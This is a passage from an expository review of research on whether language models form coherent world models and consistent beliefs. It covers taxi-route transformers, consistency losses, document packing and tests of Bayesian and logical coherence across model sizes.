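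The tasks also differ in difficulty. A network can get most comparisons in a ranking right by giving each item an approximate position on a scale, and a random guess is right half the time. Random shuffles of 1,024 states have no such scale, and a random guess is right about once in a thousand. The training objective is a less likely explanation. Betz and Richardson used blank-filling and text completion rather than pure next-token prediction, but their networks were still incoherent after pretraining.

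In all these experiments, the loss on the seen text did not determine what the models predicted for the entailed facts, but other features of training did. In Detkov and Thomson's worlds, the deciding feature was the format, and the type of network made little difference. In Zhang and Chen's corpus, only the Baton design learned to answer the new two-step questions, and whether it kept that ability depended on which tokens it had to predict.

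## A street map learned from taxi routes

A city's street network resembles Detkov and Thomson's artificial worlds, with intersections as states and turns as actions. A map shows exactly which turns are possible. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether next-token training gives a model one consistent picture of Manhattan. They trained transformers from scratch on routes between the start and end points of taxi trips. Each route consisted of a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions, without the intersections in between. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

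The models' top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the routes a model generated, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Their method used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route required it. When they added random errors to real routes at the model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

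### Two routes to the same corner

Suppose that going north and then east from a hotel leads to the same corner as going east and then north. Any continuation that is legal after one route is then legal after the other. If a model allows "east, south" after the first route but rules it out after the second, its two predictions can't both be right about the same streets. Vafa and colleagues call their test for this kind of cross-context contradiction *compression*, because a model should compress all the routes to a corner into one state. (The destination is also part of the state, since reaching it ends the trip.)

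Their second test, *distinction*, checks whether a model can tell different corners apart. Suppose the next corner to the north also allows turns north and east, but a driver who goes east from there can't then turn south. The two corners allow the same next turns, so only a longer continuation such as "east, south" separates them.

Both tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1957 result about formal languages. Under the theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation is allowed after only one of them, but that continuation may be many steps long.

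Checking one turn at a time can therefore miss a lot. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven makes predictions that don't depend on the board at all, yet with 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

The compression test compared two routes of equal length that had reached the same corner and were headed for the same destination. The model generated 30 complete continuations of the first route, and the pair passed only if every turn in all 30 also had a probability above 1% after the second. The distinction test measured precision, the share of differences between a model's continuations that are real, and recall, the share of real differences that the model reproduces.

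They also tested the models with detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives all results in percent, and a model with the true map would score 100 throughout.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
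|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 10 | 35 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 0 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 100 | 5 | 37 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 74 |

When the detours used the model's least likely legal turn instead of a random one, the random-walk model's last figure fell from 74% to 51%.

The compression score depends heavily on the choice of a 1% threshold. For the random-walk model, the score was 16% at a threshold of 10% and 99% at one in a million. But at the lowest threshold, distinction recall fell to 11%, because the model counted as allowing almost any turn. Of the thresholds tested, one in 10,000 gave the best balance, with 79% compression and 97% distinction recall.

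### What the loss requires on each kind of route

For random walks, a contradiction between two routes raises the loss. Suppose a walk has reached corner $v$ after $t$ turns, its destination is $d$, and no walk is longer than $M$ turns. The walks choose each turn uniformly at random, so the best prediction for a turn that leads to a neighboring corner $u$ is

$$P(u\mid v,d,t)\;\propto\;\sum_{m=0}^{M-t-1}R_m(u,d),$$

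where $R_m(u,d)$ is the probability that a random walk starting at $u$ is at $d$ after $m$ turns. The formula doesn't include the earlier corners. Two routes of equal length to the same corner therefore have the same best prediction, as in Case 1 of the two-prompt calculation.

When the training text consists of shortest routes, the loss rarely penalizes the contradiction. A driver forced to take a detour is usually no longer on a shortest route, so that context hardly ever occurs in the training text. The compression test also used random walks, few of which would be shortest routes. Even in contexts that do occur, the best predictor gives almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the shortest route. The low distinction recall is therefore partly a result of predicting the training text well.

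The scores fit this account, but the random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-route model (1.5 billion parameters rather than 89 million) and had about 40 times as much training data. The model trained with simulated traffic is a better comparison because it was as large as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in total (8.4 billion over five passes, compared with 4.7 billion in one pass). Its compression score was only 5%, so size and the amount of training can't explain the difference, although the random-walk model saw more distinct routes.

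Models trained on the board game Othello showed the same contrast. A model trained on synthetic games passed the compression test 98% of the time, while one trained on championship games almost never did. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' choices, 97% of the first model's games remained valid, compared with 5% of the second's.

So varied training text can make a contradiction costly if it includes enough of the contexts in which the contradiction arises.

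### A correct map used unreliably

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) report finding an accurate map inside the same random-walk model, although the impossible street map had suggested that the models' picture of the city was incoherent. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal state at least 90% of the time. In 89% of cases, a probe also recovered where a legal turn would lead. When they replaced the signal for the taxi's position with that of another corner, the model usually gave the correct turn for the new corner.

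The errors occur when the model loses track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space of about 244 dimensions, so their signals overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, interference from other intersections can make an illegal turn more likely. Strengthening the correct signal throughout a route raised the compression score from 52% to 69%. It also raised the success rate from 63% to 72% when the detours were the least likely turns.

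Most of the errors occurred in states that are rare in training. States at least 60 turns into a route and still at least 20 turns from the destination made up 0.1% of the training distribution. In a test with more distant destinations, they made up 5.4% of states and accounted for 57% of illegal moves. If the model gave illegal turns 10% of its probability in every such state, its loss there would rise by 0.105 nats, but its average training loss would rise by only about 0.0001 nats.

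These findings also change what a low compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues sampled 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct corner from the network after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. In those 94 pairs, the model had encoded the same location after both routes but made errors later in the continuation. With 60 fixed pairs of 12-turn routes, moving the destination from at most 4 turns away to more than 60 turns away lowered the score from 98% to 17%.

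The model's outputs still contradict each other because it uses one good map unreliably, not because it has two conflicting maps. The models trained on shortest routes seem to have had poorer maps. In those models, the same method reliably identified the current intersection for only 13% to 17% of intersections, although a different probe recovered the position much more often, at least in the smaller model.

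Further training on random walks reduced the contradictions. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller model for 300,000 steps. By step 10,000, its internal features gave the exact set of legal turns for 99% of intersections, and that figure did not improve afterward. But between then and the end of training, the compression score rose from 8% to 48% and success with detours from 29% to 77%. Coherence can thus keep improving long after a model has learned which turns are legal, at least when the relevant contexts occur in the training text.

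The compression score alone does not show that a model has learned the map. At step 200, the score was already 40%, although fewer than 2% of the model's routes stayed on real streets. Two routes can pass the test if the model gives both the same wrong continuations.

### A later test with new tasks

Three of the original researchers later tested whether models apply what they have learned to new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law of gravitation. For a network given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found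 Newton's law every time.

They also trained models on Othello and on movement along a line, then fine-tuned them on small datasets whose labels depended only on the true state. The models tended to give the same label to different states with the same legal next moves. In one Othello test, a model often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still got the legal moves right. These tests measure how a model learns a new task, so they don't directly show that the model's original predictions conflict.

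The taxi model also groups intersections by their legal turns, but Beckmann and colleagues found that this can be useful. If the model mistakes one corner for another with the same legal turns, its next turn will still be legal, and its record of recent positions can help it recover its correct location.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Attention lets a network use the whole route for each prediction, so next-token training doesn't require it to summarize its position in one compact state. *Multi-token prediction* adds losses for tokens further ahead, which the network must predict from its current state. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that this makes the network's internal states more similar for routes that share a future, even if their next turns differ.

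Multi-token prediction can also create false connections. If the training text contains the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, the shared ending can strengthen a link from A to D, even though the text never contains that link. On an artificial street network, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the average probability of an illegal shortcut from 0.002% to 0.013%. Zhong and colleagues reduced this to 0.008% by adding losses that tie each prediction to the internal state the model later reaches and to the embedding of the token it must predict.

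In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small additional network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They proved that if this and next-token prediction both succeed perfectly, each state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. Two routes to the same corner could still produce different states, because a state could contain all of this information and also record the route.

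The table gives the results in percent. The two studies used different training routes and detour rates, so only results from the same study are comparable.

| Study and training routes | Objective | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, shortest routes, 1% detours | Next token | 10.8 | 69.2 |
| | Eight tokens | 11.4 | 71.6 |
| | Eight tokens, with the added losses | 14.3 | 73.3 |
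| Teoh and colleagues, random walks, 75% detours | Next token | 65 | 85 |
| | Several tokens | 64 | 95 |
| | Next token and next internal state | 71 | 95 |

Multi-token prediction alone made little difference to compression in either study. It clearly helped with detours on random walks, but the gain was within the margin of error on shortest routes. Multi-token prediction lowered distinction precision on shortest routes from 35.7% to 29.3%, and the added losses did not restore it. Even with those losses, the model failed the compression test about 86% of the time, so changing the objective helped much less than training on more varied routes.

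Predicting the next internal state may also help less than the table suggests. Beckmann and colleagues retested two of the random-walk models using the original test code and found compression of 52% with next-token training alone and 56% with the additional objective. When the detours were the least likely legal turns, the success rates were 77.5% and 78.5%.

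## Scoring related texts together or adding a consistency term

Multi-token prediction changes what a model predicts within a text, but the loss still scores each text separately. Developers can change that by putting related texts in one context, so that the model reads one while predicting the other, or by adding a loss term that depends on the answers to separate prompts.

### Related documents in one window

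Developers usually pack documents into a training window at random, so the earlier documents don't help predict the later ones. *In-Context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) filled each window with related documents instead. It kept the next-token loss and changed only the document order.

To order the documents, they used a retrieval model to turn each one into a vector, then linked each document to the 10 with the most similar vectors. They removed near-duplicates, which a model can predict by copying. They then looked for a path that visits every document once and moves between similar documents as often as possible. This is a version of the traveling salesman problem, and finding the best path is infeasible for 235 million documents, so they used a greedy method. It starts at a document with few links and keeps moving to the most similar unvisited neighbor. When no unvisited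 neighbors remain, it jumps to another document with few links. Finally, they cut the path into training windows of 8,192 tokens.

Shi and colleagues trained models with 0.3 to 7 billion parameters on 306 billion tokens of web text, once in this order and once in random order. The table gives the percentage of questions the models answered correctly, both from memory and with ten Wikipedia passages in the prompt.

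| Document order | Natural Questions, from memory | Natural Questions, with passages | TriviaQA, from memory | TriviaQA, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.0 | 28.5 | 49.3 | 48.1 |
| Related | 17.0 | 32.2 | 48.0 | 51.6 |

The models got better at using text in their context window but no better at recalling facts. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models memorize less. This makes sense because a model can copy a fact from an earlier document in the window instead of learning it, just as it can copy a name that recurs within a document.

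The training loss was also lower with related documents, but the excess loss may not have been, because a related document makes the next one more predictable and so lowers the minimum possible loss too. The models also had lower loss on test documents in random order, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

### Agreement within a window but not across windows

Suppose half the documents on a topic answer a question "yes" and half answer "no", and neighboring documents agree 80% of the time. If the loss scores each document separately, the best prediction is a 0.5 probability of "yes". If two neighbors share a window, the best probability of "yes" for the second is 0.8 when the first answer is "yes" and 0.2 when it is "no". This lowers the average loss on the second answer by 0.193 nats.

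The loss now favors agreement within a window, but only because neighboring texts in this corpus tend to agree. If they usually rebutted each other, the best predictor would contradict whatever it had just read. Agreement within windows also reduces agreement across them, since a model that would have given 0.5 everywhere now gives 0.8 in some windows and 0.2 in others. Joint scoring would not make Dragonevskiy's two writers agree either, because grouping each writer's texts would make the writer easier to identify and move the best predictions from 0.8 and 0.2 toward 1 and 0.

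One of Shi and colleagues' tests also supports this. On questions where the supplied passage contradicted what the model had learned, training on related documents raised the score for following the passage from 39.6% to 45.8%. A model that follows its context more closely will contradict itself more often when contexts disagree.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect weaker connections across windows. Two sentences in the same window can interact in every layer of the network, but a sentence in an earlier window can affect a later one only through a small change to the weights. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning* that, for a simplified transformer, this limits how strongly the output can depend on the combination of the two sentences. With $L$ layers and a learning rate of $\eta$, the limit is roughly that of a network with $L-\tfrac12\log_3(1/\eta)$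 layers that reads both sentences together. At a learning rate of one in a million, the difference is about six layers. That would be a small handicap for a deep network, although they point to evidence that the real gap is larger.

Grouping related sentences in training can help memory a little. After ordinary pretraining, three small GPT-2 models each answered fewer than 50 of 20,000 questions from memory. A further 10% of training on windows of related sentences raised this to about 250, still only just over 1%.

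Later results are mixed. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned them to answer questions that draw on several articles. The models had to write out the relevant articles from memory before answering. For Gemma 2 2B, putting two related articles in each window raised accuracy from 58.6% to 63.7%.

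This gain depended on changing the pairs each time the model went through the articles. With the same pairs throughout, accuracy was 57.0%, slightly worse than with one article per window. The model also misremembered the content of about a third of the articles whose titles it recalled correctly, compared with about a sixth when it had seen each article alone. A fixed partner seems to tie the memory of an article to one context, while a changing partner forces the model to predict the article from many. (The pairs came from the benchmark's own lists of articles for each question, so the model may also have learned which articles belong together.)

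In pretraining from scratch, separating documents has worked better than grouping similar ones. *SkyLadder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared random packing, packing by similarity and a mask that stops the model from attending to other documents in the window. The mask gave the lowest loss on held-out text at every window size and consistently higher benchmark scores, which the paper attributes partly to shorter contexts. Meta used such a mask for Llama 3. With the mask, the loss on each document doesn't depend on the other documents in the window.

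### A penalty for breaking a rule

The other approach adds a term that compares answers directly, as Pres and colleagues recommend. A common choice is the *semantic loss*. Let $F$ be a rule that links the answers to several yes/no prompts, and let $p_i$ be the probability of "yes" to prompt $i$. The loss is

$$-\ln P(F),\qquad P(F)=\sum_{z\ \text{obeys}\ F}\ \prod_{i:\,z_i=\text{yes}}p_i\prod_{i:\,z_i=\text{no}}(1-p_i),$$

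where each $z$ is one combination of answers. $P(F)$ is the probability that answers sampled separately, one per prompt, will obey the rule.

Under the rule $F$, exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. If the model assigns probability $p$ to "yes" for the statement and $r$ to "yes" for the negation, the probability of satisfying the rule is $P(F)=p(1-r)+(1-p)r$. When $p$ and $r$ are both 0.6, this is $0.24+0.24=0.48$, and the semantic loss is $-\ln 0.48\approx 0.734$ nats.

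Its gradient differs from that of the next-token loss in one important way. With respect to the log-odds of $p$, the two gradients are

$$\underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)(2r-1)}{P(F)}}_{\text{semantic loss}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{w\,(p-q)}_{\text{next-token loss}}$$

where $q$ is how often "yes" follows the first prompt in the text and $w$ is that prompt's share of the text. Only the semantic gradient contains $r$, the answer to the other prompt. At 0.6 and 0.6 it is 0.10, so training lowers $p$, and by symmetry $r$ as well. If the model were more confident in the negation, with $r$ at 0.9, the gradient on $p$ would be 0.46. If neither prompt occurs in the text, the next-token gradient is zero, while the semantic gradient stays the same.

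The semantic loss can be higher for coherent probabilities than for incoherent ones. The coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.654, while the incoherent pair 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.301. This is because $P(F)$ treats the answers as independent samples, and uncertain answers often conflict when a model samples them separately. The loss therefore penalizes uncertainty even when the probabilities are coherent, and it reaches zero only when the model is certain that one answer is true and the other is false.

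Training directly on the two log-odds would bring both probabilities to 0.5 if they started at exactly 0.6, but that balance is unstable. If they started at 0.61 and 0.60, training would eventually push the higher one to 1 and the lower one to 0, whether or not the answer with the higher probability was true.

### What trained systems gained

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025), Calanzone, Teso and Vergari fine-tuned models with the semantic loss on facts and rules from *BeliefBank* (2021), such as "an albatross is a bird" and "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly". They tested Llama 2 on facts that appear only as conclusions of the rules. The table's first column is an F1 score, which balances missed truths against false positives. Each of the other two gives the share of cases in which the model's own answers obeyed the rule.

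| Model and further training | Correct on facts | Consistent on negation | Consistent on implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 70B, none | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 7B, ordinary training on facts | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 7B, semantic loss for negation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 7B, semantic loss for implication | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 7B, semantic loss for both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

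Training on both rules produced large gains, and the 7-billion-parameter model became much more consistent than the untuned model ten times its size. But training on one rule did not teach the other. After training on implication alone, the model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Training on negation alone lowered consistency on implication from 0.45 to 0.14.

Comparing answers also contributes less to the gain on implication than it seems to, because Calanzone and colleagues told the model which premises were true. When a premise is true, the only permitted combination is "yes" to both premise and conclusion, so the semantic loss becomes $-\ln p_1-\ln p_2$. The two terms are separate, as they would be if the conclusion had been in the training text. Much as in Betz and Richardson's self-training, the method turns an entailed fact into a training target.

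Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven kinds of thing and tested it on 85 kinds. With 5% of all the facts, when the training set included few conclusions, the semantic loss scored 0.92 on implication and ordinary training scored 0.82. With 75% of the facts, both methods scored 0.98, so a separate consistency term adds little once the training text includes enough of the conclusions.

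Some of the gains carried over to other facts. After training on rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, Llama 2 7B was tested on 432 subcategories. Its F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and its consistency on negation from 0.26 to 0.42, but its consistency on reversed implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The models trained on implication were also more consistent on EntailmentBank, a separate set of multi-step science arguments. That result is weaker evidence because the test counts an error only when a model labels the premises true and the conclusion false, so a model that labeled everything true would get a perfect score.

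In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked instruction-tuned models to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers still in the context. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. If a model's beliefs were coherent, its first prediction would already match the average of its later ones, so the researchers added a loss that pulls early predictions toward later ones without using the correct answers.

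Training on one set of commonsense questions greatly reduced the drift, and the improvement carried over to two other benchmarks. Accuracy hardly changed, so the greater coherence brought little new knowledge. On the three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.2%, 80.5% and 78.0% when asked directly, and 62.3%, 81.5% and 78.0% once trained and given one of its own sampled answers in the prompt.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) studies models that learned coherence from their training targets, with no extra term in the loss. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user chose. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the user's actual choices. Another was trained on the sometimes incorrect recommendations of a program that updates its beliefs about the user by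 Bayes' rule.

On new users, the second version agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the first. Some advantage is unsurprising, since only the second version had trained to imitate the program. But Tsvilodub and colleagues also inserted a different belief about the user into the network's internal state. The second version usually changed its recommendation when it should have, while the first did little better than chance. Even the second version only partly followed Bayes' rule in using its beliefs, and the tests covered only this task.

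### Agreeing on a wrong answer

The main objection to consistency training is that a model can become consistent by making all its answers wrong. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) notes that the semantic loss is zero whenever all the probability falls on combinations that obey the rule. For example, a model that is certain the earth is flat, and certain that "the earth is not flat" is false, has zero semantic loss. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their method stabilizes beliefs whether or not they are correct.

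Joyce's theorem only partly answers this. As in the rain example, moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 is guaranteed to lower the log loss. But the semantic loss keeps pushing the probabilities toward 0 and 1, and the guarantee doesn't cover that further move. If the model gave 0.99 to the false statement and 0.01 to the true one, the log loss would be 9.2 nats.

A more practical approach is to combine the consistency term with training on known answers, as developers usually do. Suppose that only the statement appears in the text and that "yes" follows it 90% of the time. The next-token loss holds $p$ near 0.9, and the semantic loss then pushes $r$ toward 0, so the model learns to answer a second prompt that never appears in the text. If the two terms have equal weight, $p$ settles at 0.95 instead of 0.9, which adds only 0.021 nats to the next-token loss at each occurrence. A larger problem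 arises if the 90% reflects a popular misconception, because the consistency term then spreads the misconception to the second prompt. Calanzone and colleagues add that training on incorrect rules can make a model less consistent and less fluent.

Whether consistency improves accuracy seems to depend on the method and the rules. *BeliefBank* describes a system that stores a model's answers and uses a solver to flip those that clash most with the others. This made the answers more accurate as well as more consistent, whereas earlier methods that fine-tuned models for consistency had little or no reported gain in accuracy. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested the semantic loss on 18 prediction tasks outside language modeling. With correct rules, the average F1 score rose by at most 0.02, but on sudoku it rose by 0.11 to 0.15. Sudoku's rules exclude almost every wrong solution,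 so a consistent answer is likely to be right. By contrast, the rule for negation allows two consistent answers, one of which is always wrong.

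## Coherence of pretrained models at different sizes

Developers would have less need for a consistency term if larger models became coherent through pretraining alone. Two studies of pretrained-only models seem to disagree about whether this happens. In one, larger models updated their probabilities more closely in line with Bayes' theorem. In the other, larger models failed some simple logic tests more often than small ones.

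### Belief updates and Bayes' theorem

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models change their probabilities by the right amount when they read new evidence. One test item concerns a speaker's favorite author, who might be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". Imran and colleagues took three kinds of probability from separate runs of the model:

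- The prior is the probability of each name after "My favourite author is".
- The likelihood is the probability of "social observers" after a text that names the author and continues "I prefer reading".
- The posterior is the probability of each name when the sentence about social observers comes first.

For two possible answers $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' theorem requires

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}}_{\text{observed update}}\;=\;\underbrace{\ln\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}}_{\text{expected update}}.$$

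The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over all combinations of answers, evidence and introductory text.

Suppose a model initially assigns Shakespeare twice the probability of Austen, and assigns "social observers" four times as much probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. The expected update toward Austen is $\ln 4=1.39$ in log-odds, which should make Austen twice as probable as Shakespeare. If the model instead assigns them equal probability after the evidence, the observed update is only $\ln 2=0.69$, half the expected size.

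A left-to-right model can violate this equation and still assign coherent probabilities to strings, because the likelihood and posterior prompts put the sentences in a different order. The predictor with the lowest loss would satisfy the equation if writers paired authors and tastes in the same proportions whichever they mentioned first. Seo and Lim used the same equation to compare the two directions of parent–child facts.

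Imran and colleagues used GPT-4o to write items in ten categories, which gave 6,460 comparisons per model. The table shows the smallest and largest models listed for each of five families. "Slope" is how much the observed update grows for each unit of expected update, and "same direction" is how often the observed and expected updates have the same sign.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Same direction (%) |
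|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4 → 67.9 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7 → 73.7 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4 → 74.3 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8 → 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3 → 75.8 |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a 0.906 correlation with the logarithm of parameter count. That figure partly reflects differences between old and new families, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and trained on far less text than Qwen 2.5. But the coefficient also rose within each family, by 0.10 to 0.12 for each tenfold increase in size. The Pythia models give the cleanest comparison because they all trained on the same text.

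Every model's updates were too small on average. The ideal slope is 1, and the highest in the table is 0.482. An imperfect correlation by itself lowers a fitted slope, because the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two sides' standard deviations. Dividing by the correlation leaves ratios of 0.50 to 0.74, so the updates were also less spread out than they should have been. Imran and colleagues found smaller slopes when the evidence was a less probable piece of text, but they don't know why.

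Even the largest models updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Some of these errors matter little, because some of the evidence was designed to favor none of the answers, so the expected update was presumably close to zero.

In four Pythia models tested at several points during training, the coefficient tended to rise with longer training, but the trend was not statistically significant. A test of four models from one family could easily miss a modest effect, and the taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues studied did become more consistent with further training. Still, this is the only direct test here of whether more training on the same kind of text makes a given language model's updates more coherent.

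A coefficient of 0.5 is also hard to interpret in absolute terms. Imran and colleagues suggest testing networks with random weights, which would show how much of the coefficient comes from training.

### Logical rules across prompts

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 pretrained-only models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, against rules that link predictions made in different contexts or different predictions in one context. For example, if "dog" is a valid completion of "A Golden Retriever is a", then "mammal" must be valid too.

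Next-token probabilities can't express this directly. The probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" are shares of the same total, so raising one leaves less for the other, although both words are correct. Richardson and colleagues therefore treat each word as a separate yes/no event, namely that it is an acceptable continuation. They turn the next-token probability $p$ into a probability $\hat p$ for this event with the formula

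$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=e^{H}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy over the most probable tokens, which together make up a fixed share of the total probability, between 80% and 95%. The factor $e^H$ is roughly the number of plausible continuations. If there are 50, a word needs a probability of only about 2% to count as more likely acceptable than not.

In one example, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", where there are about 53 plausible continuations. By the formula, the event has a probability of 0.23. Without "not", the word's probability is 0.000033 and the event's is 0.002. (The paper gives 0.58 and 0.001 for the two events, which don't follow from its formula, but the contrast is the same.)

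The next step is to calculate the probability that the events obey a rule if each is drawn independently, as in the semantic loss. A model passes an item if this probability is higher than it would be with every event at 0.5. For example, the implication from "dog" to "mammal" excludes one of four combinations, in which "dog" is acceptable and "mammal" is not, so a model must score above 0.75 to pass.

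The items came from two databases of facts, and another language model filtered out unnatural or incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage of items passed by the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Rule | Example | Gemma 3, 270M → 12B | Llama 3, 1B → 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward implication | If it is a dog, it is a mammal | 79.7 → 45.2 | 68.7 → 50.0 | 82.8 → 64.1 |
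| Transitivity | If it is a dog and every dog is a mammal, it is a mammal | 81.0 → 40.4 | 52.7 → 35.2 | 76.4 → 56.4 |
| Negation | Either it is a dog or it is not a dog, but not both | 18.5 → 19.2 | 23.1 → 22.7 | 17.2 → 20.9 |
| Exclusive categories | Either it is a mammal or it is a reptile, but not both | 48.7 → 54.7 | 64.0 → 60.0 | 58.2 → 65.9 |
| Exclusive places | Either Paris is in France or it is in Germany, but not both | 18.5 → 23.8 | 31.5 → 16.1 | 9.1 → 12.6 |

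Larger models did much worse on implication and transitivity. Size made almost no difference on negation, where all 12 models passed between 15.9% and 23.1% of items.

### Next-token likelihood as a logical formula

Richardson and colleagues also describe the pretraining loss in these terms. For a text $w_1,\dots,w_n$, let $M_j$ be the event that $w_j$ is an acceptable continuation of the words before it. Consider the formula that joins all these events with "and":

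$$F=M_1\wedge M_2\wedge\dots\wedge M_n.$$

Only one combination satisfies $F$, the one in which every event is true. Its probability is therefore a single product. If each event has the model's unadjusted next-token probability, then

$$-\ln P(F)=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p(w_j\mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1}),$$

which is the next-token loss added up over the text. Training on next-token loss is thus the same as training a model to satisfy a conjunction of the tokens that occurred.

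No satisfiable formula about the same $n$ events rules out more combinations than this conjunction. Richardson and colleagues measure a formula's strength by the number of bits one learns from its being true. The conjunction carries $n$ bits, the negation rule 1 bit and the implication 0.42 bits. They prove an upper bound on the gradient that contains a factor of 2 to the power of the number of bits, and suggest that the conjunction's strength may therefore help explain why next-token loss trains models so well.

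This explanation seems weaker than the bound suggests. For a long text, the factor is enormous, but the probability of the whole conjunction is tiny, and so is its gradient. The factor and this gradient largely cancel, and the gradient of the loss is just the sum of the individual tokens' gradients.

The result is more useful for showing what the loss leaves out, because the conjunction contains no "if" or "not". If the training text completes the phrase with "dog" in one place and "mammal" in another, a model that accepts both words also satisfies the implication. But if the text only uses "dog", the conjunction can be true even when the model doesn't accept "mammal". In a real network, raising the probability of "dog" also lowers the probability of "mammal".

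### Why larger models may fail the implication test

The larger models' lower scores may reflect better text prediction rather than worse reasoning. A better predictor may favor "dog" over the equally true "mammal" because people usually write "dog". This is an interpretation, but a small calculation shows how such a preference could lower the scores.

A model can fail this test by matching the word frequencies in the text exactly. Suppose that people complete the sentence with "dog" 90% of the time, "mammal" 5% of the time and one other word 5% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies has no excess loss. If we calculate $H$ from all three words, the event probabilities are 0.93 for "dog" and 0.07 for "mammal". The implication then has a probability of 0.14, far below the pass mark of 0.75. A model with no information about golden retrievers that gives ten words a probability of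 10% each would get 0.751 and narrowly pass.

The paper's own analysis partly supports this reading. In all three families, the average event probability of the broader word fell as model size increased. In Gemma 3, it fell from 0.70 to 0.45, while the average for the more specific word rose from 0.53 to 0.70. The 270-million-parameter model gave "flea" a probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78 as completions of "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of". The 12-billion-parameter model gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. Evidently the larger model can identify the animal and puts most of the probability on its more specific name.

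This example also shows a second cause. The small model passes partly because it assigns a low probability to the animal being a flea, and an implication with a false premise counts as true. To remove this advantage, Richardson and colleagues scored the models on whether they accepted all the true statements in an item together. On the implication items, the decline disappeared for Gemma 3 (39.5% for the smallest model and 40.7% for the largest) and for Qwen3 (51.6% and 53.3%). It remained for Llama 3, which went from 60.8% to 43.9%.

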